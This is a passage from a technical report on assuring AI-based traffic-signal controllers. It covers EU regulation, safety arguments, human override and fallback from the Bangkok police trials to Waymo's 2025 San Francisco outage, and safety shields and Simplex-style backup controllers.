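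Timing software behind a monitor therefore probably counts. A vendor could argue more convincingly that it doesn't if the roadside controller also enforced crossing times, maximum reds, safe sequences and railway preemption, because far fewer failures could then hurt anyone. But the draft fits the statute poorly. Its general rule for infrastructure covers only components that perform a protective function, and it justifies the traffic-light example by treating the software as protective, which is a strained description of a program that minimises queues.

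The European Commission (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### The United States and the Netherlands

The Netherlands makes a good comparison because it is replacing its older signals with networked ones, much like those in the Commission's example.

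| | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Signal hardware | American controller and cabinet standards, plus state specifications | EN 12675, with nationally chosen classes |
| Security of AI in control systems | Voluntary guidance led by CISA | The same guidance, which the Dutch cyber security centre co-wrote |
| AI timing software | No comparable federal duty | AI Act duties, if the road authority is a critical entity |
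| First check of the AI | The buyer, if it chooses to | The vendor's own assessment |

The American approach depends heavily on the buyer. A state with a laboratory, like Florida, can test products and refuse the bad ones, while a small town has to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Dutch road authorities will get documents that American cities have to negotiate for, but not until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Neither country's rules set a minimum standard for how a learned controller should behave when its detectors fail.

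The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is also likely to settle the Florida researchers' dispute with Yunex over who must turn off insecure services. It requires manufacturers to ship digital products, with or without AI, in a secure default configuration and to provide security updates. High-risk AI systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity duty by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act.

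### A safety argument for one learned controller

A safety argument starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller, testable claims. For example, a city might want to replace actuated control with a learned controller at the crossroads with left-turn arrows on the main road and a pedestrian crossing. The main claim would be that the change does not put road users at greater risk.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could still fail |
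|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic never has green together for more than half a second | Two engineers check the controller's and the monitor's tables separately against the street, and the monitor has passed this year's test | Both engineers work from the same wrong drawing |
| Every change leaves enough time to clear: 5.1 seconds for cars, 17 for pedestrians | On a bench, the software asks for early changes thousands of times and the controller refuses | A later update alters the settings |
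| The sequence never creates a yellow trap | Testers try every possible switch between phases | Emergency priority bypasses the rule |
| Nobody waits more than two minutes | The controller enforces a maximum red while the software asks only for the main road | The limit applies only to detected road users, and a detector is dead |
| Bad data make the junction fall back to its stored plan | Testers feed in false counts and disconnect detectors | The false counts look plausible |

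The first four claims can be tested with a manageable number of checks. This junction has five useful phases: both directions ahead, both left arrows, all northbound traffic, all southbound traffic, and the side road with its pedestrians. Each can switch to four others, which makes 20 switches. Two of these, from "both directions ahead" to "all northbound" or "all southbound", create the yellow trap. A technician could try all 20 in an afternoon, and the result would hold for any neural network the city later installed behind the same controller.

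The last claim is the weakest because there is no complete list of the ways data can be wrong. The city can't prove that it will catch every false count, but it can work out how long it has to catch one.

If false counts cut the main road's green to its 7-second minimum and give the side road its 40-second maximum every time, the cycle takes 57.2 seconds, including two clearance intervals. Each main-road lane can then serve about 220 cars an hour (1,800 × 7 / 57.2). If 550 arrive, the queue grows by 330 cars an hour, and at 7 metres per car it reaches a junction 300 metres upstream in about 8 minutes. To prevent this, the fallback has to start within 8 minutes. A city can write that limit into a contract and test it.

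With a longer minimum green of 20 seconds on the main road, each lane could serve about 510 cars an hour, and the queue would take more than an hour to reach the upstream junction. Drivers on the side road would sometimes wait up to 13 seconds longer when the main road is empty. That seems a good trade, and setting the minimum requires no knowledge of the model.

The argument also leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to list. For example, the learned controller might stop traffic more often and cause more rear-end crashes. Only crash and near-miss records from the street could show this, and collecting enough of them at a single junction would take many years.

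### Whether the old safety layer is enough

Some engineers would say that a city needs no assurance of the AI itself, because a simple, well-tested device can limit what a complicated, untested AI does, and the city only has to trust that device. There are good reasons for this approach. The conflict monitor limited what a hostile intruder could do in Michigan, and the bench tests above stay valid when the vendor updates the model. Documents about a neural network's training would add little, since nobody can use them to predict how it will treat a particular queue. They also cost money, which favours large vendors and may keep small towns on worse signals.

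On conflicting greens this view is right, as long as the city keeps testing its monitors.

A limit protects only against the hazard it was written for. Most cabinets got their limits when an engineer also chose the plan and could use common sense to avoid hazards the limits did not cover. An engineer would not normally hold a side road on red for ten minutes or create a yellow trap at every second change. Once software chooses the plan, somebody has to check that the controller prevents such outcomes.

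Some projects also change the limits themselves, as Petrie plans to do with its all-red time. Where a city relies on a camera to extend the clearance for cyclists, as Pradhan's design would allow, the camera model becomes a safety function. The safety evidence for the old layer doesn't cover that model, so the city would need evidence of how often it misses cyclists at night and in rain. The rest of the AI needs much less evidence: a list of everything it can request, proof that the controller blocks dangerous requests, and a timed test of the fallback.

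## What happens when people take over

Limits in a roadside controller protect road users only from hazards that somebody anticipated. For other hazards, cities rely on a police officer or control-room operator to step in. Officers can run a single jammed junction about as well as a good fixed plan, but they do worse when queues extend farther than they can see. Machines that stop until a person responds can also cause jams when many of them need a response at once.

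### Override and confirmation

"Human control" can mean two things. With an override, the automatic system keeps working until a person replaces or stops it. With a confirmation, the system pauses at certain decisions and waits for a person to approve them.

The difference between override and confirmation matters most when nobody responds. If nobody overrides the system, it keeps changing the lights, which is harmless on most days but not when the timing is bad. A system that needs confirmation makes no change until someone approves it. Override therefore depends on somebody noticing the problem, and confirmation depends on having enough staff to answer every request in time.

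### Why cities need a way to take over

Suppose a burst pipe floods the side road just beyond our crossroads. Nine cars wait at the stop line, unable to cross. The detectors register the same queue they would on a busy afternoon, so the controller keeps giving the side road a green light that nobody can use. An officer at the kerb sees the water, closes the road and gives its green time to the main road. Crashes and processions cause similar trouble. Satyapal Yadav, an assistant commissioner of the Gurugram traffic police, told Hindustan Times that officers override the signals for congestion and for "unforeseen instances like waterlogging or route diversions".

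Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. Holding up 200 commuters so that a funeral can pass is a choice about whose time matters more, and a city can question or overrule the person who made it. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review of language-model systems for transport, concludes that fallback and rollback should stay with verified controllers and "accountable operators" until better evidence justifies giving the models more authority. The EU's AI Act also requires that people be able to overrule high-risk systems.

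The third reason is recovery from an attack. If an intruder controls the timing software, a command sent through it may never reach the lamps, and the screen may falsely show that it did. A person at the cabinet can operate the signals without the software or the screen. American water utilities also fell back on manual operation during the attacks of 2026.

The argument for human override holds only if the override is harder to reach than the software it replaces. The engineers who jammed traffic in Los Angeles in 2006 were control-room staff who misused their knowledge of the system. An override that works from any office computer would give an intruder a second way into the system.

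### What people lose by watching

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic case against relying on people. It discusses chemical plants and aircraft, where designers automate the routine work and leave an operator to handle whatever goes wrong. Her central irony is that designers remove people because they consider them unreliable, then leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

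Operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and will have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely.

Operators need time to understand what a system is doing. Manual plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior. An operator responding to an alarm has had no such preparation and must act on very little information. Similarly, a traffic control-room operator who opens a junction's camera view for the first time that day has to guess how long the queue has been growing.

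Bainbridge cites studies from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the monitoring, which raises the problem of who notices when the alarms fail.

These limits get worse in larger cities. An operator who checks 300 junctions for 10 seconds each needs 50 minutes to check them all once. In the false-count example from the safety argument above, the main-road queue reached the next junction in about 8 minutes, so the operator would probably miss it without an alarm.

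Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a broken-down van blocks one of two lanes. An adaptive signal lengthens the green for that approach, and the queue stays roughly normal until the green reaches its maximum. The queue then grows quickly, and the operator has to deal with the problem at its worst. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor unusual changes in their own behaviour and "fail obviously".

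She also argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, while people can manage those that leave several minutes to work out what is happening. By this reasoning, the conflict monitor should handle conflicting greens. A person has time to deal with growing queues, closed roads and processions, provided that an alarm or a phone call alerts them.

Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, none of which concerned traffic. Police who work the signals by hand every evening will not lose the skill, because frequent alarms and interventions give them practice. The risk of losing it is greater in a city where the AI works well and staff rarely intervene. Bainbridge thought that such systems might need the largest investment in training. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance for road operators from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises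 designers to give staff one task at a time and to avoid automating so much that staff become bored.

### Gurugram: overrides without a protocol

In September 2026 the Hindustan Times spent a week checking junctions in Gurugram and found police relying heavily on manual signal control along Golf Course Extension Road and the Southern Peripheral Road and at Vatika Chowk, particularly in the evenings. An officer near Vatika Chowk said that staff switched to manual to prevent kilometre-long queues. Yadav said that they "often have to switch off the automatic timers" and that "there are no specific protocols we follow".

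Manoj Saini, who looks after the road authority's traffic signals, said the aim was "zero manual intervention" and that the authority was working with the police on how to achieve it.

The cameras cover only the last 20–30 metres before the junction, so an officer who can see 200 metres down the road has better information than the software. But an officer who takes over one junction also changes the traffic that reaches the next one, where the adaptive system is still coordinating the signals. Without a protocol, nobody has to record when or why an override began, or when automatic control resumed.

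It is hard to judge from Gurugram's experience whether the police improve traffic. They take over when traffic is worst, so a simple comparison would show longer queues under manual control even if the officers did an excellent job. A fair test would alternate evenings of manual and automatic control at the same junctions. Researchers in Bangkok ran almost exactly this test in the 1980s.

Zero intervention is a poor target because a city could reach it by discouraging officers from overriding signals in a flood. A better measure would be the number of overrides for ordinary congestion, since improved detectors and timings could make those overrides unnecessary.

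### Why officers hold the green for so long

Officers who control signals by hand nearly always use very long cycles. Each change of phase wastes a few seconds while one stream stops and clears the junction. At a crossroads with two phases and a 5.1-second clearance interval after each, a cycle loses about 10 seconds. That leaves 83% of a 60-second cycle for green, 94% of a 180-second cycle and 98% of a 500-second cycle.

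Lengthening the signal cycle from one minute to three adds a good deal of capacity, but lengthening it from three minutes to more than eight adds very little. The flow of cars also tends to weaken during a long green, as turning lanes empty, gaps open and drivers further back start late. If the flow averages just 5% less during the 500-second cycle than during the 180-second one, the junction serves fewer cars with the longer cycle.

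Mahalel, Shiftan and Gur (1991) compared police control with an actuated signal at real congested junctions and found that the police got more vehicles through, mainly because long cycles wasted less time. They also measured a significant fall in the rate of flow as greens grew longer. They argued that an automatic controller could adopt the police strategy. *Police control of traffic* (Pretty, 1974) found that a single busy junction in Brisbane performed about as well under police control as under signals.

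Officers also seem to follow similar rules wherever they work. In *Analysis and Modeling of Manual Traffic Control for Signalized Intersections*, Parr (2014) found that police in different places extended the green for busy directions while trying to avoid long gaps in the traffic. He used these habits to build a model that could replace an officer in a simulator. If a program can copy most of what officers do in a normal rush hour, they are mainly needed for abnormal ones.

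### Police against fixed timings in Bangkok

The most careful comparisons come from Bangkok, where police routinely switched signals to manual for several hours a day. In *Control of Congestion at Highly Congested Junctions*, May and Montgomery describe a March 1985 test at a junction that handled 8,600 vehicles an hour at its peak. The signals followed a fixed plan with a 180-second cycle on some days, and police controlled them manually on others. The police cycles lasted 180 to 380 seconds, and manual control took up to four officers at once.

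The plan did badly at first. An earlier attempt in November 1984 failed because the researchers had misjudged the traffic, and in March they adjusted the timings four times. By the last pair of days, total delay was only about 3% lower under police control than under the plan.

Drivers going from east to west waited an average of 102 seconds under the police and 247 under the plan, while drivers going from west to east waited 213 seconds under the police and 95 under the plan. The police had tried to keep the eastern approach clear because they could see it from the controller.

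The police were impressed enough to keep the new plan for a trial of a true override, with an officer on site who would step in only if necessary. Roadworks ended the trial after two weeks, and the officer never had to step in. The trial also freed several officers for other work.

A second test that July covered four linked junctions on one main road. *Control of Congestion in Highly Saturated Networks* (Quinn, Montgomery and May, 1988) reports that coordinated fixed timings cut delay by an average of 6% compared with police control, and by 21% on one day without incidents. Each junction belonged to a different police precinct, so there was little coordination between the officers.

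In 1987 the researchers studied a whole network of streets under a single precinct, whose officers coordinated well. The table compares averages from four days of police control and five days of automatic control, between 3:30 and 6 p.m. The automatic queue length is averaged over four of the five days.

| | Police | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled by all vehicles, per hour | 4,755 km | 4,968 km |
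| Time spent by all vehicles, per hour | 413 hours | 477 hours |
| Average speed | 11.5 km/h | 10.4 km/h |
| Average queue on Rama I Road when its green began | 426 m | 295 m |

Traffic covered 4.5% more distance under automatic control but took 15% more time, so each kilometre took about 10% longer than under police control. This result is uncertain because the automatic days had worse weather and more incidents, and some of them began with congestion left over from the morning. The shorter queue on Rama I Road also suggests that automatic control helped drivers just outside the measured area, where nobody timed trips.

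The results of a smaller survey were different. On the main west–east road, traffic averaged 8.0 km/h under police control in March and 9.6 km/h under automatic control in May. On a second road, the speeds in the two months were identical. The police did not know about this survey. In the main experiment in April, when more than 60 survey staff were working around the police, traffic on the west–east road averaged 10.8 km/h under police control. April was a school holiday, which probably explains part of the increase since March, but the officers may also have tried harder because they knew researchers were comparing them with a machine.

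The automatic system was weakest at handling incidents. Quinn and colleagues advised the police on how to deal with a crash or a breakdown without going back to manual control, but the officers switched to manual anyway because it was easier. That choice is understandable in a Bangkok rush hour, and the Gurugram police seem to have reached the same conclusion almost 40 years later.

### Football traffic in South Carolina

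Clemson University's home football games draw more than 80,000 people to a town of about 12,000 permanent residents. Cherukumalli (2016), in *Handling Traffic for Major Events*, used video and queue counts from the 2014 and 2015 seasons to model three junctions that officers ran. The study then used software to calculate the timings that would minimise delay for the same traffic, and compared the two in a simulator. Adding up the delays for each movement in the busiest five minutes gives these totals:

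| Junction | How officers controlled it | Officers' cycle | Optimised cycle | Total delay with optimised timings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 123 and US 76, before a game | Push button | 174 s | 65 s | 25% lower |
| US 76 and Perimeter Road, after a game | By hand in the road | 397 s | 130 s | 24% lower |
| College Avenue and US 123, after a game | By hand in the road | 509 s | 205 s | 49% lower |

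The officers did best at the first junction, where they could see the ends of the queues. They cut the average wait on the busiest approach to 6 seconds, against 14 under the optimised timings, which saved about 100 drivers 8 seconds each. But 29 drivers turning left from another approach each waited 57 seconds longer, so the total delay added was about twice the time saved. An officer watching the busiest approach might not notice that delay.

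At College Avenue the queues ran well over a kilometre. The officers could not tell which one was longest, and they kept a light green after its traffic flow had weakened. In the simulation, eastbound drivers going straight on waited almost 10 minutes on average, compared with under 4 minutes with the optimised timings.

This comparison favours the software, which calculated its timings from traffic counts that nobody had until after the game, while the officers had to judge the traffic as it arrived. An automatic controller running on the day would have had the same difficulty, and more if its detectors covered only the last 30 metres. The simulated queues also differed from the measured ones by up to 17%. Even so, the thesis identifies a specific mistake, which is that officers tend to hold a green light until the queue has gone instead of ending it once the flow drops.

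Police in Gurugram take over the signals to prevent kilometre-long queues, and Clemson's officers made their worst decisions in those conditions. Better information might help officers more than a ban on manual control. Cherukumalli suggests that officers at neighbouring junctions tell each other about their queues.

### People with a view from above

*BEVLight* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants used a web page to control a simulated junction seen from above. Every 10 seconds they ranked all the available phases from best to worst, and they could hover over a phase to see which lanes it would serve. The researchers compared each session with MaxPressure, a widely used automatic rule that favours the movements with the longest queues relative to the space ahead of them. They kept only the sessions in which the person achieved a shorter average wait than MaxPressure, to use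 as training examples for an AI controller.

The researchers discarded the sessions that people lost, which left more than 5,000 decisions, or about 14 hours of control. The remaining sessions show that people can beat a respectable automatic rule when they see the entire junction, but the experiment does not measure how often they do. Each participant had only one junction to control and no other tasks.

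In street studies, hand control roughly matches well-set signals at one saturated junction, can beat signals whose cycles are too short, and does worse than optimised timings where officers can't see the queues. These studies compared officers with fixed or actuated signals, so they don't show how officers would compare with a learned controller. They also mostly measured ordinary congestion, while the case for an override rests on emergencies. *Effect of Manual Traffic Control on Evacuation Time Estimates* (Parr, Herrera and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that little research has measured the benefit of hand control during evacuations.

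### San Francisco: cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Police directed traffic at some junctions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 driverless cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes the car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the employee advises the car but does not drive it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars.

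Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's transport regulator, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which draws on the mayor's text messages, give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals went dark, and the cars coped without notable problems for several hours |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed down |
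| 17:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspended its service and sped up the work of parking or recalling its cars |
| 20:24 | The chief executive told the mayor that all the locations he had reported were clear |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority's account of a public hearing in March, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's count. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. The area had 829 cars, which each stopped about twice on average.

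According to the same account, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters who were responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called the gap between that wait and the 30 seconds the law requires "massive".

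Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that some of the long stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. But one car stopped in the middle of a junction holds up everyone behind it, so a system can succeed most of the time and still block the streets.

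### How a queue for answers grows

The trouble began suddenly because a backlog builds once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars send 25, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and the newest must wait 7.5 minutes for an answer. If requests then drop to 15 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another half hour. Had cars sent only 19 requests a minute, there would have been hardly any backlog.

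The queue of requests eventually stops growing, but only because much of the fleet is stationary and blocking the road. Those cars cannot reach another dark signal and send a new request.

Staffing for an average day does not help much in a blackout, when all the cars request help at the same time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, serving every city where the company operated. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

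Some experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios. Waymo said in its filing that the cause was the volume of requests. Either problem would stop a car that will not move without an answer, so confirmation requires both enough people to respond and a working network.

Suspending the service was closer to an override than answering cars one by one, and it worked better because a single decision covered the whole fleet. But it came about an hour after the backlog began, and cars already stuck still needed individual attention. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. Remote help that treats each car separately is badly suited to that.

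### Removing the confirmation

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, the company's product director, said that cars that know about a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

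This should prevent a repeat of the same jam, but it also removes the person who might have stopped a car from making a mistake. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the remote staff changed what a car was about to do. If they nearly always approved, the check added delay and little safety. The number of stoppages can't show which was the case, because, as Waymo notes in its filing, nobody can be certain the help was necessary in each case without an expert review of every stop.

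Outside experts wanted more human backup as well as better software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, said companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been much worse. Remote staff would also have faced blocked roads and fires, and a car could not safely have assumed that every dark junction was an ordinary four-way stop.

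### Confirmations at a traffic signal

Staff can't approve every choice a learned controller makes. Even if approval were required only in unusual conditions, requests would arrive in bursts, because a storm or a football match disrupts many junctions at once. If a signal held its current phase while waiting for approval, everyone else would stay on red. Requiring approval is tolerable only if the junction does something sensible in the meantime, such as running its stored plan.

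Human confirmation works better when there is time to spare, as in the Chinese deployment of Traffic-R1, where experts approve routine plans a day ahead. If a reviewer is ill, the old plan can stay in place for another day without leaving anyone stuck.

Reviewers may still add less than a city expects. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added work. She also saw a logical problem in asking a person to check software bought because it decided better than people. The person can't verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This suggests asking traffic signal reviewers about things they can judge, such as whether a plan allows enough time at the school crossing.

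It also matters whether people give their input before or after the software does. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom experiment on ordering stock in which 69 volunteers each played up to three games. In the first arrangement, a conventional algorithm advised the player, who made the decision. In the second, a language model built on the algorithm's advice before the player decided. In the third, the player gave the language model guidance and the model decided. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to slant the results afterwards.

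Traffic authorities could borrow this design and have control-room staff handle the same simulated crash by approving an AI's plan, by setting the AI's priorities beforehand, or by taking over completely. To match the real job, each operator should oversee dozens of junctions, and some incidents should happen at the same time.

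## How to arrange override and fallback

An officer or operator can take over a junction more easily if its signals are already working sensibly. A city can arrange this by giving each junction an ordered set of modes, so that when one part fails, the signals drop to a simpler mode that works without that part.

### Five modes for one crossroads

At our crossroads, the fallback order could be learned control, then actuated control, a stored fixed plan, flash mode and finally a police officer. Learned control needs the AI computer, the detectors and the roadside controller. Actuated control works without the AI, and a fixed plan works without the AI or the detectors. Flash mode needs only power, lamps and a flasher, and an officer needs no equipment.

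The signals should drop only as far down this order as the fault requires, because a lower mode is not necessarily safer. A busy junction, for example, is safer on a stored plan than in flash mode.

| Mode | What starts it | Who or what may order it | How fast | How normal working returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned control | Normal running | The traffic management centre | At an ordinary phase change | Not applicable |
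| Actuated control | The AI's messages stop, its counts fail a check, or a queue reaches a set mark | The roadside controller by itself, or one operator | Within 10 seconds of lost messages, otherwise at the next phase change | Automatically after 30 minutes of good data, but after three fallbacks in a day only when an engineer agrees |
| Stored fixed plan | Detectors fail or disagree, or staff suspect an attack | The roadside controller by itself, or one operator | Within one cycle | An engineer checks the detectors against a count by hand |
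| Flash mode | The conflict monitor trips, or somebody turns a switch in the cabinet | The monitor, a technician or a police officer | Half a second for conflicting greens | A technician finds the cause, resets the monitor and restarts the signals through red |
| Police officer | Dark or flashing signals on a busy road, a crash, a flood or a procession | A police supervisor or the officer at the scene | Within 20 minutes at the busiest junctions | The officer turns the switch back and tells the control room |

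The half second comes from the American cabinet standard. The other times are suggestions that a city would adjust for each junction. An officer can also take over directly from any of the other modes.

Switching among the top three modes need not disturb drivers. It changes only where the phase requests come from, so the current green continues and the next phase change gets its usual clearance interval.

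Dublin already uses a shorter version of this arrangement. McCann explains in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin* that the city's signals normally follow central adaptive control, which sets every timing except the safety timings. If communications fail, a junction runs on its own local timings or on a stored plan that keeps it in step with its neighbours. The system also has fixed-time plans for junctions with faulty detectors.

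The stored plan has to be a good one, as Park City found when its signals gave every direction equal time. Road Traffic Technology's *The SCATS® Specialists*, a supplier's page, describes a newer controller that keeps the fallback up to date by saving the timings SCATS has been using and running them if the connection fails. But timings saved while detectors were dead or counts were false would be as bad as the live timings they replaced, so a city should also keep a plan that an engineer has approved.

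### Limits that stay on under remote control

The roadside controller's limits on greens, reds and clearance times protect road users only if they stay in force while another computer is in command. According to Siemens' handbook for its ST950 controller, the local maximum-green timers normally have no effect under central control. An AI that sent its requests through such a link could hold one green indefinitely unless something else limited it. Testers should therefore check that the limits work while the AI is in control.

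### Blocking unsafe choices

A shield is a program that stops unsafe choices before they take effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield in front of the learning program, like the masking described earlier, gives it only safe actions to choose from. A shield behind the program checks each choice and replaces only the unsafe ones. Engineers build the shield from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, so they do not need to understand the neural network.

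A good shield also acts early enough. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. A shield that enforces a maximum red also has to act before the limit. Suppose drivers on the side road and in the main road's turning lanes have been waiting since the same moment, and nobody may wait more than 120 seconds. If the turning lanes go first, the side road has to wait for a clearance interval of 5.1 seconds, a green of at least 7 seconds and another clearance interval of 5.1 seconds, at least 17.2 seconds in all. The shield therefore has to end the main road's green within 102.8 seconds of the start of the wait.

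Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield of the first type for a simulated junction in Lemgo, Germany. They drew the junction's eight phases as a map, with arrows for the permitted changes and timing rules attached to the arrows. For example, one phase with a pedestrian crossing must last at least 10 seconds before the crossing turns red. At each step the program can choose only phases that the map allows, and it must change phase when the current one reaches its maximum length.

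Even with the map, the program sometimes ended the green for one road, held every signal on red, and then gave the green back to the same road because new cars had arrived. This was safe and may have earned the highest reward, but it could confuse or annoy drivers. Müller and Sabatelli banned it with an extra rule, which made training more stable and final performance slightly worse.

The proposed street version sends the program's choice straight to the part that operates the lamps, with no separate safety layer, because the shield guarantees a safe choice. That guarantee holds only while the shield's software is intact. If the shield runs on the same computer as the AI, a bad update or an intruder could change both. The roadside controller should also enforce the same rules.

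The designer also has to decide what happens after the shield blocks a choice. Suppose both main-road directions have green. The learned controller's first choice is to switch to all southbound traffic, which would create a yellow trap, and its second choice is the side road. If the junction ignores the blocked request, the controller may repeat it every few seconds while the side road keeps waiting. If the shield takes the highest-ranked permitted choice instead, the side road gets its green. Al Rafi and colleagues tested this kind of substitution on simulated junctions with American phase rules, and it reduced the loss of performance with every training method they combined it with.

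*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) uses a shield to improve traffic flow. The shield can overrule a junction's controller when queues become unbalanced, but each change carries a penalty, so it intervenes only when the benefit is large enough. It also updates its model of the traffic while running. In a simulation where a motorway accident sent traffic onto smaller roads, the shield kept cars moving, while the unshielded controller caused a jam. But a shield that learns from traffic data can also learn from false data, so it can't replace fixed limits.

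### A simple controller behind a complex one

Shields check one choice at a time. The Simplex design instead monitors the results and switches control to a simple, trusted program if a complex one is driving the system toward an unsafe state.

Simplex began as a way to install new software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, pointed out a problem with the usual protection, in which several identical computers vote. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old software outvotes the new. If they upgrade a majority and the new software has a bug, the whole system fails. Simplex avoids this by pairing two different programs that meet the same safety requirements. The new program runs the system, and the old one is ready to take over.

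*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. A fast but unproven program sorts the list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. Boeing's 777 airliner uses the same idea. Its normal flight software is complex, and the backup uses simpler rules from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

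A choice of signal phase is harder to check than a sorted list because its effects appear only as queues grow or shrink. In such cases, Sha's rule is to allow any command that leaves the system in a state from which the simple controller can still recover.

For a traffic signal, this means switching before a queue gets too long. Suppose the next junction on our main road is 300 metres upstream. When the simple controller takes over, the main road may have just turned red, so its next green could be 50 seconds away (a 40-second green for the side road and two clearance intervals). The cars at the back of the queue might need another minute to start moving. At 550 cars an hour in each lane, about 17 more cars join in that time, adding about 120 metres to the queue. The switch therefore has to happen when the queue reaches 180 metres.

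In the earlier example of false counts, the queue would pass that mark after a little under 5 minutes. Neither an AI relying on those counts nor a camera covering only the last 30 metres would detect this. A single wire loop 180 metres from the stop line could trigger the switch if a car stood on it for, say, 20 seconds. The loop should connect directly to the roadside controller and should not feed the AI.

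According to Sha, the simple controller must be protected from faults in the complex software, act in time, and keep working despite the faults that engineers expect. Actuated control behind an AI can meet the first two conditions, but it may fail the third because dead detectors affect it as well as the AI. It therefore needs a fixed plan as its own backup. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a similar arrangement for cars, in which two backup controllers take over at different safety margins.

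The first condition is harder to meet when an intruder is trying to defeat it. *S3A* (2012) uses Simplex against malware and puts the simple controller and the switching logic on separate hardware from the complex controller. NoTraffic's product already has this layout, but it protects the junction only if the AI device cannot change the old controller's settings.

Simplex remains a standard approach for AI that engineers cannot fully verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the last layer of protection because testing before deployment can't cover every situation. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* mentions the closest published example in traffic control, a 2024 design that switches between a learned controller and a cyclic fallback depending on data quality. Dublin uses a less ambitious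 fallback on its streets.

### Returning to learned control

In the original Simplex design, once the simple controller takes over, it stays in charge. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to switch back to the neural network and to retrain it while the simple controller is running.

A city has a reason to return to learned control after a fallback, because it has caused less delay than actuated control in simulation. But if the junction returns too early, it could alternate between modes, and a temporary fault or an attacker could keep triggering the change. The conditions for returning should therefore be stricter than those for leaving. In the table, one bad check is enough to leave learned control, but returning takes 30 minutes of good data. Retraining should wait for an engineer, since the data that caused the fallback may have been false.

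### Into flash mode and out again

Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of California's signal rules, requires every signal to have an independent flasher and a manual switch that starts flash mode. The signals must keep flashing even if somebody removes the controller or the conflict monitor. A technician can therefore replace a suspect controller without turning the signals dark.

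A person at the switch, like the monitor, may start flash mode at any moment, whereas a scheduled change has to come at a safe point in the cycle. Unless the danger is immediate, the person can choose a better moment than the monitor can. A field guide from McCain, a maker of signal equipment, advises technicians to stop the signal timing first, check that traffic has stopped on every approach, and only then start flash mode.

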